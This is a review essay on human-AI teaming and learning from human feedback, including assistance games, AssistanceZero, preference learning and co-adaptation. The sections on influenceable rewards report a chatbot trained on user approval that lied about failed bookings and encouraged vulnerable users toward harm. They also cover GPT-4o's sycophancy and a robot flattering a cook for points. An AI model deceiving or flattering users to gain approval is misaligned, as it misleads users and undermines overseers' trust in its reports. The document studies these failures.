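These calculations depend on the robot knowing how the chef behaves. If its model of the chef is wrong, it may stop asking when it most needs an answer. Suppose the onions are closest to hand, and the chef takes one 80% of the time whichever dish they are making. Two onions then give no evidence about the dish, but the robot still calculates a 94% probability of soup and starts cooking. It expects 9.1 points and gets 2.5 on average. With a better model of the chef, it would have asked and earned 9.

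Behaviour alone can't show which model is right. On the podcast AXRP (2020), the researcher Rohin Shah agreed with the host, Daniel Filan, that someone who pursues a goal perfectly looks exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and always does the worst possible thing. The robot needs an assumption about how people's actions relate to their goals. A common one is that people usually choose better actions but sometimes make mistakes:

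P(a) is proportional to exp(βQ(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a to the person, and β controls how reliably they choose the best action. If taking an onion is worth 1.4 more than taking a lettuce and β is 1, someone choosing between the two takes the onion 80% of the time. If β is 0, they choose at random, and if β is 5, they almost never take the lettuce. Malik and colleagues' method works with this model as well as with a perfectly rational person.

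The formula still assumes that people know what they want. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies people who are still finding out, such as a cook who has to try coriander to discover whether they like it. In its simulations, a person repeatedly chose between options with unknown payoffs while a robot tried to help. The robot improved the choices of all four kinds of imperfect learner when it had the correct model of how they learned. When it assumed that they already knew their preferences and only made occasional mistakes, the results could be worse than with no help. Such a robot would take the cook's first taste of coriander as a sign that they like it.

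*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) warns that even small errors in the inferred reward can lead to harmful behaviour. It proposes that the robot instead increase the person's *empowerment*, their ability to influence what happens next. A kitchen robot could keep the counter clear and all the ingredients within reach without guessing the dish. This avoids some mistakes, but the robot would also miss chances to finish a job the person has obviously started.

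### Actions and button presses together

The robot can also check what it learns from the person's actions against what they say. In *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), people made pizzas with a robot that passed them ingredients. The robot learned from how they assembled the pizzas and from feedback they could give by pressing buttons.

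The method assumes that one set of preferences applies to both partners. Someone who likes to finish one pizza before starting the next will work that way and will want ingredients in that order. Each time the person acts, the system records that they preferred that action to the others available. If they press the positive button, it records that they preferred the robot's action to its alternatives. If they press the negative button, it records the reverse. It then looks for the preferences that make all these choices most likely.

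Suppose the robot is estimating whether someone prefers to make one pizza at a time or several together, and starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. An action that fits the person's preference is worth 1 more to them than an action that doesn't, and β is 1. They finish the first pizza before touching the second, which raises the probability of "one at a time" to 0.73. The robot then passes an ingredient for the second pizza too early, and they press the negative button, which raises the probability to 0.88.

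In simulations, combining both kinds of evidence gave better estimates of people's preferences than using only one, and Candon and colleagues report a similar trend with real people. This is useful for busy cooks, who may press few buttons but are always doing something. But people don't always want a robot to work as they do. A cook who moves quickly with a knife might want the robot to move slowly, and a single shared preference for speed could not represent that difference.

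### A building assistant in Minecraft

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in very small worlds. A researcher on the bandit study writes in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* that the approach never gained much traction because it was too hard to apply to large models and complicated settings. By 2022, developers usually trained a reward model on people's preferences instead, without a person working alongside the AI.

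*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied assistance games to a problem with around 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, whereas earlier studies had fewer than 20. Each goal is a house that a person builds in a simplified version of the video game *Minecraft*, while an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The space is 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, and each position can hold one of ten types of block, including air. Both players can move, place blocks and break them. Every correct placement or removal adds 1 to their shared reward, and every incorrect one subtracts 1.

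The assistant can learn from the person's reactions, though it can't ask questions in words. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, it worked out the right height and removed the others.

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns directly from reward. The assistant learned to do almost nothing. Early in training, most of its guesses about where to put blocks were wrong, and its reward also depended on what the builder was doing, so the clearest pattern it could learn was that placing blocks loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but the researchers warn that this could encourage an assistant to stop the person from working so that it can do the work itself.

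A new algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting the person's plan from choosing the assistant's actions. It is based on AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by looking ahead through possible moves. AlphaZero can calculate the result of every move because it is given the rules. The building assistant isn't given the plan or the person's next action, so a neural network predicts both. It estimates how likely each type of block is at each position in the finished house, and how likely the person is to take each action.

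To choose a move, the assistant simulates many sequences of actions. In each one, it picks an action for itself, draws an action for the person from the network's predictions, and estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the person might want. If it is 70% sure that a block should be wood, placing wood there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. If it is 40% sure, the same move is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, and the assistant does better to work elsewhere or wait for more evidence. After each round of practice, the network learns from the builder's actual plans and actions and from the moves the search rated highest.

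The researchers tested both algorithms on 1,000 games with a simulated builder and houses that the assistants had not seen in training.

| Assistant | Share of house finished | Builder's placing and breaking actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with the researchers' adjustments | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

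AssistanceZero did just as well when the researchers turned off the search after training, so its advantage over PPO doesn't come from extra computation during the game.

### Learning to predict real builders

An assistant that works well with a simulated builder may work badly with a real person, so Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of how people build. They recorded 18 sessions with five people, and an experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions. Some models learned to imitate these recordings, while others learned to build as efficiently as possible without using them. A third kind, called piKL, looked ahead for efficient moves but stayed close to what the imitation model would do.

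| Model of the builder | Error in predicting people's actions | Share of house finished in 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Efficient (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the person did, so lower is better. An error of 1.89 corresponds to a typical probability of about 15%, and one of 12.23 to about one in 200,000. The imitation model predicted single actions well, but its small mistakes added up and it built too slowly. The piKL model came close to real people on both measures.

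Assistants trained with the efficient models generally did worst when the researchers paired them with the other models, and those trained with piKL did best. This supports the objection about wrong models, but it also suggests a practical answer, because a few recordings of real people, combined with some planning, were enough to train a useful assistant.

The researchers then compared an AssistanceZero assistant trained with piKL with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted the builder's next action and took it when confident, like autocomplete. The other was trained further on recordings of the experienced human assistant. With a simulated builder, these two reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 240 and 241, respectively, while AssistanceZero reduced them to 179.

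Sixteen people also tried the assistants. Each built the same house once for practice and then four more times in varying order: alone, with the second imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. They rated helpfulness from 1 to 5, giving the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and were impressed by how it learned from corrections.

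The study was small, and participants could see a transparent blueprint of the house, so they knew exactly what they wanted. A person still deciding what to build would be harder to help. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human feedback. They point out that single actions in this game are hard to judge, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up.

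AssistanceZero also solves only the assistant's half of the original game, because the model of the builder stays fixed during training. The assistant learns to respond to the person, but the simulated person never learns to teach the assistant. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues study a version with repeated interaction. The person knows something that the assistant can't see, and the assistant learns only from the person's actions. They present the first algorithms proven to learn efficiently in this setting. They measure success by how close the pair's total reward comes to that of the best joint policies chosen in hindsight.

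Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that language-model assistants could learn in a similar way. Each message would count as an action, and the reward would depend on whether the assistant completed a simulated user's task, which the assistant doesn't know. A coding assistant, for example, might have to pass tests that neither it nor the user can see. It would gain nothing by persuading the user that faulty code works and would have a reason to ask what the code is for. This could avoid the problem in Kongsilp's customer-service simulation, where customers thanked the assistant for jobs it hadn't done. The method would still need simulated users who behave like real ones.

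### Comparing recordings of the whole team

AssistanceZero has access to the builder's plan during training because the researchers choose it. *Incorporating Human Flexibility through Reward Preferences in Human-AI Teaming* (Bhambri, Verma and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that never observes the reward. In its version of the assistance game, called the Human-AI Preference-based Cooperation Game, the person also compares pairs of recordings of both partners at work. The robot learns a reward model from these choices with the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Christiano and colleagues' method.

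It adds two properties of the person to the assistance game. *Human flexibility* is the set of policies the person is willing to follow. A cook who always fetches their own bowl has one policy, while a cook who might also take a bowl from the robot has at least two. *Access to the human's policy* is the share of training during which the robot can find out what the person would really do:

access = episodes with the person's real actions / all training episodes

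The robot learns most easily when the person follows one known plan and acts it out throughout training. Bhambri and colleagues call this *specified orchestration* and treat it as a rough upper limit on how well such a robot can learn. It takes a lot of the person's time, because training can take millions of steps. At one step per second, a million steps would keep the person busy for more than eleven days without a break.

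To find out how people feel about being flexible, the researchers had 20 people play a version of Overcooked with a helper agent. In the adaptive condition, participants decided how to respond to the helper. In the fixed condition, they followed a plan they had been given beforehand.

| | Adaptive | Fixed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who completed the task | 12 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Average time from first to last action | 93 seconds | 46 seconds |
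| Frustration when deciding what to do next (1–5) | 2.75 | 2.2 |
| Frustration when relying on the helper (1–5) | 3.0 | 2.6 |

In the adaptive condition, only six people took the bowl the helper passed to them, and two of those six finished the task. Ten fetched their own bowl, and all ten finished. The remaining four presumably did neither. The paper gives inconsistent figures for the length of the whole session, but people took longer in the adaptive condition by every measure. They also found it more mentally demanding on average, although they felt about equally efficient in both conditions.

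Bhambri and colleagues conclude that people find it easier to follow a fixed plan than to adapt. However, in the fixed condition, the screen highlighted the next suggested action in red. Participants could succeed by following these prompts, so the experiment also compares making decisions with following directions. A cook who had chosen a plan might find it harder to carry out without the prompts. The adaptive condition may also have come first for everyone, in which case practice would explain some of the difference.

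Bhambri and colleagues tested three existing preference-learning algorithms with simulated people. A program supplied the person's actions and chose between the recordings. In one set of tasks, two cars shared a road, and the AI's car had to overtake the person's on the side the person preferred. In another, each partner controlled part of the same simulated robot. With a two-legged walker, for example, the person moved the right leg and the AI moved the left.

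All three did best with specified orchestration. They did worse when the simulated person switched between three policies from one episode to the next, especially when the partners had to control a single body. The AI had to find one way of acting that suited all three policies, and the switching also made it harder to learn the reward.

Performance fell much further when the AI had no access to the person's actions and used random ones instead. It also dropped sharply when access ended partway through training. Access ended halfway through training on the road tasks, and after the first 100,000 steps, a tenth of the total, on a running robot.

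Guessing the person's actions at random can make a robot's good plan look bad. In Overcooked, each cook has six possible actions at every step. Suppose the robot's plan works only if the person makes three particular moves in a row. A cook who knows the plan makes them every time, but a cook who moves at random makes them on average once in 216 attempts, so nearly every recording of the plan would show a failure. When the real person compares two of these recordings, their choice mostly reflects what the imaginary cook did, and the reward model learns little about the robot.

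Random actions are a very poor model of a person, and Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the robot learn to imitate the person instead. This looks promising because 18 recorded sessions were enough to build useful models of people in the Minecraft results. A kitchen robot could watch a cook for a few shifts, practise with an imitation of the cook, and then ask the real cook to compare recordings. It would still need to detect when the cook's habits change, because an imitation based on last month's shifts would keep fetching its own bowl even after the real cook had started accepting bowls from the robot.

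## Do people shape the agent, or does the agent shape them?

Working with a robot may lead a cook to start accepting bowls from it, while the robot learns which side the cook likes to take them from. *Identifying Interaction Patterns of Tangible Co-Adaptations in Human-Robot Team Behaviors* calls this *co-adaptation*, meaning that partners change their behaviour or their ideas about each other at the same time, while working together.

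Moghaddam and Alipour (2026), in *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, reviewed 50 works and sorted them by who adapts to whom.

| Who adapts | Works | What the category covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 23 | One-off designs in which neither side changes |
| The person | 12 | People learn what to expect from the AI, gain more or less from it depending on their expertise, or lose knowledge of their own by relying on its advice |
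| The AI | 8 | The system adjusts to one person, for example by learning from their edits or responding to their mood in a game |
| Both | 7 | Each side changes in response to the other, as when a robot and a person learn a task together |

Only 11 of the 50 works observed people for more than one episode, although habits and dependence take longer than that to develop. Moghaddam and Alipour chose works to cover as many mechanisms as possible, so their counts don't show how common each kind of study is in the field. Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) classed 84% of the papers in an earlier review, *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, as two-way, but they had set out to find two-way studies.

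People don't always adapt for the better. In Moghaddam and Alipour's factory example, employees learn where the robots give way and begin to depend on them doing so. An employee who no longer looks up when a robot approaches may know well how it behaves or may have become careless, and the difference shows only when the robot does something unusual.

### How readily will the person change?

A robot that expects its partner to adapt can sometimes lead them to a better plan. *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa, 2017) describes a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The robot works better facing the door because its sensor can then detect the way out. The person doesn't know this and may want to turn the table the other way. The table doesn't move while they disagree. If the robot always gives in, the pair will never use the better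 plan, but it may lose the person's trust by always insisting.

Their Bounded-Memory Adaptation Model assumes that people follow one of a few plans and consider only the last k steps. If the robot has been following a different plan, the person switches to it at the next step with probability α, their *adaptability*. This ranges from 0, for someone who never switches, to 1, for someone who switches immediately. Adaptability is how readily a person moves from one policy to another, whereas human flexibility is the set of policies they are willing to follow. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) explains that the limited memory also simplifies the robot's calculations, which no longer depend on the whole history of the interaction.

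The robot doesn't know α at the start, so it has to learn it from how the person responds. Suppose α is equally likely to be 0, 0.5 or 1. The team earns 20 points for the robot's plan or 15 for the person's, and loses 1 for each step of disagreement. The robot can follow the person now, or keep to its own plan for one more step and then follow whatever the person does.

| What the robot has seen | Average α | Follow the person now | Hold out for one more step |
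|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 15 | 16.5 |
| The person kept to their plan once | 0.17 | 15 | 14.8 |

The robot should therefore hold out once and then give in. A refusal rules out an α of 1 and makes 0 twice as likely as 0.5. It will sometimes give up too early, since someone with an α of 0.5 has a 50% chance of refusing the first time.

In *Formalizing Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation via a Bounded Memory Based Model*, Nikolaidis, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2016) report an online experiment in which 69 people worked with a robot through video clips. Some had the mutually adaptive robot, some had a robot that had learned their preferences by swapping roles with them, and others had one that always kept to the better plan. People were more likely to adopt the better plan with the mutually adaptive robot than with the one that had learned their preferences, and they rated its performance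 no worse. They also found it more trustworthy than the robot that always kept to the better plan, though the evidence for this is borderline (p = 0.048).

The researchers also expected that stubborn people would come to trust a robot that gave way to them, and would then adapt more themselves. An experiment in which 43 people repeated the task several times did not support this. In another experiment, with 58 people, those who had not adapted when carrying the table were also less likely to adapt when passing a robot in a corridor. Adaptability may therefore be partly a personal trait, and a robot could use what it learned about a person's adaptability in one task when they start another.

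### Practising with partners who adapt

The table-carrying robot relies on a hand-written model of adaptation. An agent could instead learn by practising with partners that adapt, but two agents that learn together tend to develop signals that nobody else understands. *NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training agents one level at a time and freezing each level before training the next.

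One study used a version of *Overcooked* with three possible salads. Each cook has to contribute one ingredient, and they can't discuss which salad to make.

| Level | Training partners | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, because researchers write its rules | Makes one particular salad, whatever its partner does |
| 1 | Several level-0 agents | Usually waits to see which salad its partner starts, committing second in 85.5% of games |
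| 2 | Several level-1 agents | Usually takes the lead, committing first in 79.6% of games |

The level-1 agents, which stand in for people who adapt, followed the level-2 agent's choice in 84% of the games in which it led. Agents that had practised only with level-0 partners committed first less often, in 23% to 46% of games, which led to deadlocks when their partner also waited.

NestRL's agent succeeded in 82% of games with unfamiliar adaptive partners, compared with 63% for the same kind of agent trained only with level-0 partners. Agents that had learned together succeeded in every game with their training partners but in 18.75% of games with unfamiliar ones. The training method seems to matter more than the agent's design, because five other designs also improved with nested training, and three of them then scored higher than NestRL's own.

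Biswas and colleagues then had 25 people play two five-game rounds with NestRL and two with PACE, an earlier method for adapting to partners.

| | NestRL | PACE |
|---|---|---|
| Games in which the team delivered a salad | 79.6% | 52.0% |
| Change over the five games of a round | Improved | Stayed about the same |

People felt less rushed with NestRL and found it more adaptive. They also rated it as more proactive, but the difference could be due to chance. The improvement within a round doesn't show who adapted. The agent may have learned to read its partner, or people may have learned that it would choose a salad and that they could follow its choice. The study also didn't test people with a nested-trained version of PACE, which had done as well as NestRL with simulated partners.

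### Changing the person who gives the reward

The robots in these studies influence their partners, but the robots' reward comes from the task. Persuading someone to turn the table doesn't increase a robot's reward unless the table gets through the door. When a person's approval is the reward, the robot can also increase its reward by changing what the person approves of.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, analyse this with a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*. It adds the person's state of mind, θ, to the usual model. This includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions, and anything else that affects how they judge the agent. The agent's actions can change θ, and the same action can then earn a different reward. If people give feedback as they go along, the agent maximises

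Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ; θₜ)

where sₜ and aₜ are the state and the action at time t, and θₜ is the person's state of mind at that moment.

Suppose that on each shift a robot can either do useful work, by telling the cook that the soup is too salty and fixing it, or flatter the cook by saying that the soup is perfect. The cook dislikes flattery at first but starts to like it after one shift. A shift of useful work restores the cook's original standards.

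| Cook's state of mind | Approval for useful work | Approval for flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | −3 |
| Used to flattery | 1 | 5 |

Over two shifts, useful work earns 4 points and flattery earns −3 + 5 = 2. Over three shifts, useful work earns 6 and flattery earns 7, and over ten, useful work earns 20 and flattery earns 42. Flattery leaves the soup salty, but a robot that plans three or more shifts ahead will still flatter the cook because it earns more points that way.

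The two versions of the cook disagree about whether this is a bad result. The original cook would score ten shifts of flattery at −30, while the flattered one would score them at 50. Carroll and colleagues make the same point with a system that can turn someone into a conspiracy theorist. The person objects at first (−100) but approves of every later step (+100 each), so the total reward is positive from the third step onwards. They also prove, for a class of simple cases, that changing the person always yields more total reward over a long enough period if average approval is higher afterwards.

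A robot that looks only one shift ahead would not flatter this cook. Carroll and colleagues list TAMER among the systems that maximise approval as people give it, but TAMER ignores future feedback, which should keep it from flattering the cook. Ignoring future feedback doesn't help when the influence is pleasant from the start. Clickbait, for instance, attracts attention immediately and loses people's trust later, so a system has to look further ahead to learn to avoid it.

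Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives, which differ mainly in whose judgement counts. In the table, useful work is the baseline for what would happen without the robot's influence.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Choice over ten shifts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The cook's during each shift | Flattery | Rewards changing the cook |
| Final reward | The cook's at the end | Flattery | Ignores any earlier objections |
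| Initial reward | The cook's at the start | Useful work | Holds the cook to old preferences |
| Natural shifts reward | The cook's as it would have developed without influence | Useful work | Can't help the cook develop further |
| Constrained real-time reward | The cook's during each shift, with influence forbidden | Useful work | Forbids teaching too |
| Myopic reward | The cook's now, with no planning ahead | Useful work | Allows influence that pleases at once |
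| Privileged reward | That of a version of the cook chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version's, and none may prefer the baseline | Useful work | May leave the agent with nothing it can do |

Most of these objectives give the right answer for the salty soup, but each fails in other cases. If the cook already enjoyed flattery when the robot arrived, the initial-reward objective would keep them that way. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no simple solution.

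### Models trained on users' approval

A chatbot experiment shows that a learner can find such strategies quickly. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model, on approval from users simulated by other language models. In each round, the chatbot talked to the users, received a thumbs up or down, and became more likely to give approved answers.

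In one task, simulated users asked the chatbot to book a flight, but the booking tool always failed. They could not see the failure, and they tended to give a thumbs down when the chatbot mentioned it. After training, the chatbot told them that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. In another task, it learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or steal, because those users rewarded support for what they already wanted.

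Most real users would probably not reward harmful encouragement, so Williams and colleagues repeated the second task with only 2% of users responding well to it. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change, and showed none when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

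The researchers tried two remedies. Mixing in ordinary safety data, even as 75% of the training data, did little to stop the harmful behaviour, though it improved the chatbot's results on the standard tests. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better. But in the booking task, the chatbot went from lying about whether bookings had succeeded to steering users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

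These results mostly show a model exploiting weaknesses that users already had. In the task closest to the case of the flattered cook, the chatbot persuaded undecided users to try something harmful, and they rated the chatbot more highly because they enjoyed the experience. Williams and colleagues call that set-up unrealistic. The conversations were also only one or two exchanges long, so the experiment can't show how a person's standards change over months.

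### The GPT-4o update

The milder problem is *sycophancy*, in which a model flatters users or agrees with them when it shouldn't. It occurred on a large scale in April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that endorsed users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

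The update had added users' thumbs up and down as an extra reward. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, which had each looked useful separately, together weakened the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. The model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse in some cases. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that separated these causes.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy, its other tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the model. OpenAI released the model and later called this the wrong decision. User approval had been used both to train the model and to support releasing it, so the trial was unlikely to reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing.

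OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the problem, said the cause was too much emphasis on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait, but it could make things worse if they get used to it, as the cook did.

### How a small bias grows

A slight preference for agreement among the people who compare answers can have a large effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how this happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. Training multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward model's score for the answer and β is how strongly training pushes towards high scores.

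Suppose a user states something false, and the untrained assistant agrees 40% of the time. The reward model gives 1 to answers that agree and 0 to answers that correct the user. After training with β at 1, the assistant agrees with probability

0.4e / (0.4e + 0.6) = 0.64

With β at 2, the figure is 0.83. An assistant that initially agreed only 1% of the time would reach about 7%, so firm knowledge of the facts limits the damage. Shapira and colleagues found such differences in reward in many of their test questions, and the differences changed the model's behaviour in every configuration they tried.

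Their remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when an answer agrees with a false belief, just large enough to prevent sycophancy from increasing. In the example, a penalty of 1 would return the assistant to 40%. This changes the rest of its behaviour as little as possible, but it doesn't reduce the original 40%. The designer also needs a reliable way to recognise such answers.

*A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) identifies and retrains the internal features of a model that are linked to sycophancy, without needing a large new dataset or a separate reward model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The model sometimes preferred answers that could weaken users' control over their own decisions, such as a direct verdict when someone asked the assistant to make a value judgement for them. But this preference was weaker than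 raw user feedback would suggest, so filtering users' approval through a model with broader aims may help, although the test used artificial questions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the evidence for every proposed remedy for manipulation as mixed, and says some remedies could make AI systems less useful, for example in education.

### Influence that people want

Carroll and colleagues point out that people may use an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot mainly because they want it to influence them. Similarly, a cook might want a robot to teach them to notice when a soup is too salty.

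People also need to know what a robot has understood. If a cook in a noisy kitchen says "wait", the robot can't be sure the cook was talking to it. Moghaddam and Alipour suggest that it say "I think you asked me to wait", so that the cook can correct it if it's wrong. The reply changes what the cook does next and probably makes the next instruction clearer. People judge an agent partly by what they have seen it do before, so an accurate picture of the robot should also improve their feedback.

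Designers can go further and teach people to give feedback that suits the learning algorithm. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) starts from the usual assumption, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. People may instead prefer the clip with less *regret*, meaning its decisions gave up less of the reward the agent could have earned.

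Suppose a robot is filling a bowl that will be worth 20 points when full. In clip A, the robot serves the bowl half-full for 5 points and the order ends. In clip B, it finishes filling the bowl, but the clip stops just before the robot serves it. Clip A has the higher total, 5 points to 0, but only in clip A did the robot give up points, losing the 15 more it could have earned. If a person prefers clip B because the robot can still earn the full 20 points, an algorithm that assumes people judge clips by their totals would wrongly take that choice as evidence that serving half-full bowls is worth little.

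The researchers taught people the scoring rules of a delivery game and then tried three ways of influencing how they compared routes.

| Method | Effect on people's choices |
|---|---|
| Show each clip's total or regret | Fitted the intended assumption better |
| Teach people to judge by totals or by regret | Fitted better in the same game; in a new game, only for totals |
| Reword the question | Fitted better in some cases |

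Showing people the numbers also led to better reward models, but a designer can do this only if they already know the true reward function. Teaching people to judge by regret improved the reward models too, while teaching them to judge by totals led to comparatively poor ones. The researchers suspect that judging by regret didn't carry over to the new game because learning both the method and the game had tired people out.

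The aim was to change how people expressed their goals without changing the goals themselves. This was easy in the experiment because the researchers had told everyone what each outcome was worth. A cook working with a robot isn't given such values, so teaching the cook to judge the robot by regret might also change what they look for in a teammate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting a system's influence on a person's preferences without trying to decide which kinds of influence are good. It would compare those preferences with how they would have developed under a baseline, such as minimal intervention by the system, and cap both the total change and the change in any one step. A cap could stop a robot from giving the cook a taste for flattery in a single work shift. But it would also slow down a cook who wanted to learn quickly, and somebody would have to estimate how the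 cook's preferences would have developed without the robot.

The same action can also be acceptable in one case and manipulative in another. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) says the difference depends on whose interests the action serves, what the user understands and whether they can still choose freely, and that current frameworks can't reliably distinguish the two. For example, a chatbot might praise a nervous beginner's soup to encourage them honestly or to win their approval. The cook could check the praise by tasting the soup, but a user who asks a chatbot to book a flight may not find out that it misled them until they reach the airport.

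## Does learning from human feedback make the team perform better?

Studies often say that learning from human feedback gives "better" results without separating four outcomes. The agent may learn faster, so that it needs fewer attempts to reach a given level of skill. It may do the task better by itself after training. The person and the agent may achieve more together, which is *team performance*. Or the person may have a better experience, with less effort or more trust in the agent. One outcome can improve without another. For example, a robot can learn quickly from a cook's feedback without the two of them serving more soup.

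Many of the results so far measure only how well the agents perform, not how well they work with people. GUIDE's trainers raised agents' success in two games, but the agents had no human teammate. The coach in M3HF improved a team of simulated chefs but did not cook with them. AssistanceZero comes closer to showing a benefit for human-AI teams, because people needed fewer actions to build a house with its help, but it learned from simulated builders, not from people's feedback.

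### What to compare the team with

Suppose a cook alone serves 10 soups an hour and a robot alone serves 12. Together they serve 18 if the robot has learned only from soup points, and 20 if it has also learned from the cook's feedback.

| Compare the 20 soups with | Difference | What the difference measures |
|---|---|---|
| The cook alone (10) | +10 | The value of adding the robot |
| The robot alone (12) | +8 | The value of keeping the cook |
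| The same cook with a robot trained without feedback (18) | +2 | The value of the feedback |

A study that compared the team only with the cook would overestimate the effect of feedback by a factor of five. The two robots and the cook also need the same amount of practice, because people get better at working with a robot whether or not it learns from them.

Training the robot also takes time away from cooking. If the cook spent five hours on training, the kitchen lost 50 soups. At two extra soups an hour, it takes 25 hours of shared work to make up for them. If ten kitchens used the same trained robot, each would need only two and a half hours, unless every cook had to teach it their own habits. If the cook has to keep giving feedback during the shift, researchers should count the soups made while the cook is giving it.

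### Five drones and an airport

*Human-AI Collaboration in Real-World Complex Environment with Reinforcement Learning* (Islam, Das and colleagues, 2023) uses a simulator in which five drones protect an airport. They have to intercept an intruder before it reaches a restricted zone. No drone can see the others. A person can take over any of them by clicking on a map to show where it should fly.

Eleven people first controlled all five drones themselves. In a second round, they watched trained drones and corrected them when necessary. The researchers used 500 winning games from each round as examples for new drones, which also learned from their own practice.

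In the harder of two scenarios, people controlling all the drones won 64% of games and a set of hand-written rules won 53%. Drones that learned without examples reached about 80%. Drones that learned from the corrected games passed 80% after 1,000 training games, while those without examples needed either 3,500 or at least 5,000 (the paper gives both figures). New drones also learned faster from the corrected games than from 500 games played by people alone or 500 played by trained drones alone. Islam and colleagues suggest this is because the corrected games were more varied. Those games covered 2,761 more locations than the human games and 4,116 more than the drones' games.

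This is good evidence that corrections speed up learning, and some evidence that they produce a better agent, since the new drones finished about 10% ahead of those without examples. But the count of 1,000 games leaves out the training of the drones that people corrected and the time each person spent on the round of corrections, about 30 to 40 minutes.

People found correcting the drones less demanding and less frustrating than controlling all of them. But everyone controlled all the drones first, so practice may explain some of the difference.

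Islam and colleagues conclude that people and AI together outperform either alone, but the trained drones achieved their reported success rates of 80% to 90% without human help. People rated their own performance higher when correcting the drones than when controlling everything, yet the paper gives no success rate for games with human corrections. That rate would have to be higher than the drones' own to support the conclusion.

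### Rewarding an agent for what its teammate gains

Agents can also learn to help a particular person do well. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, tried this in *Honor of Kings*, a five-against-five video game. They asked 30 experienced players what they wanted from a game. Players chose a high "most valuable player" (MVP) score more often than victory. They also wanted to take part in more of the action, have more highlights and collect more resources.

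Adding the person's success at these goals to the agent's reward is the obvious method, but it can reward the agent for things the person would have done anyway. When the researchers tried it, the agents followed their teammate around for the whole game and the team won far less often.

They therefore first estimated how well the person would do with the original agents, and rewarded new agents only for improving on that. If Δ is the gain from an action and Δ̂ is the average gain from helpful actions in the same situation, the training signal is

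task advantage + α × (Δ − Δ̂)

where α sets how much the person's goals count. In a kitchen, suppose the cook enjoys serving and would normally expect to serve three more soups. If the robot hands over a bowl, the cook can expect to serve four, so Δ is 1. Suppose helpful actions gain 0.6 on average and α is 2, the value used in the study. Handing over the bowl then adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 to the signal. If doing so slows down the kitchen and has a task advantage of −0.5, the total is still +0.3, and the robot learns to do it. The method can therefore lower the team's score in order to please the cook.

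The same 30 players then tested both kinds of agent, with four agents and one person on each team.

| Measure | Top 1% of players, original agents | Top 1%, helpful agents | Top 30% of players, original agents | Top 30%, helpful agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| MVP score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| Participation | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
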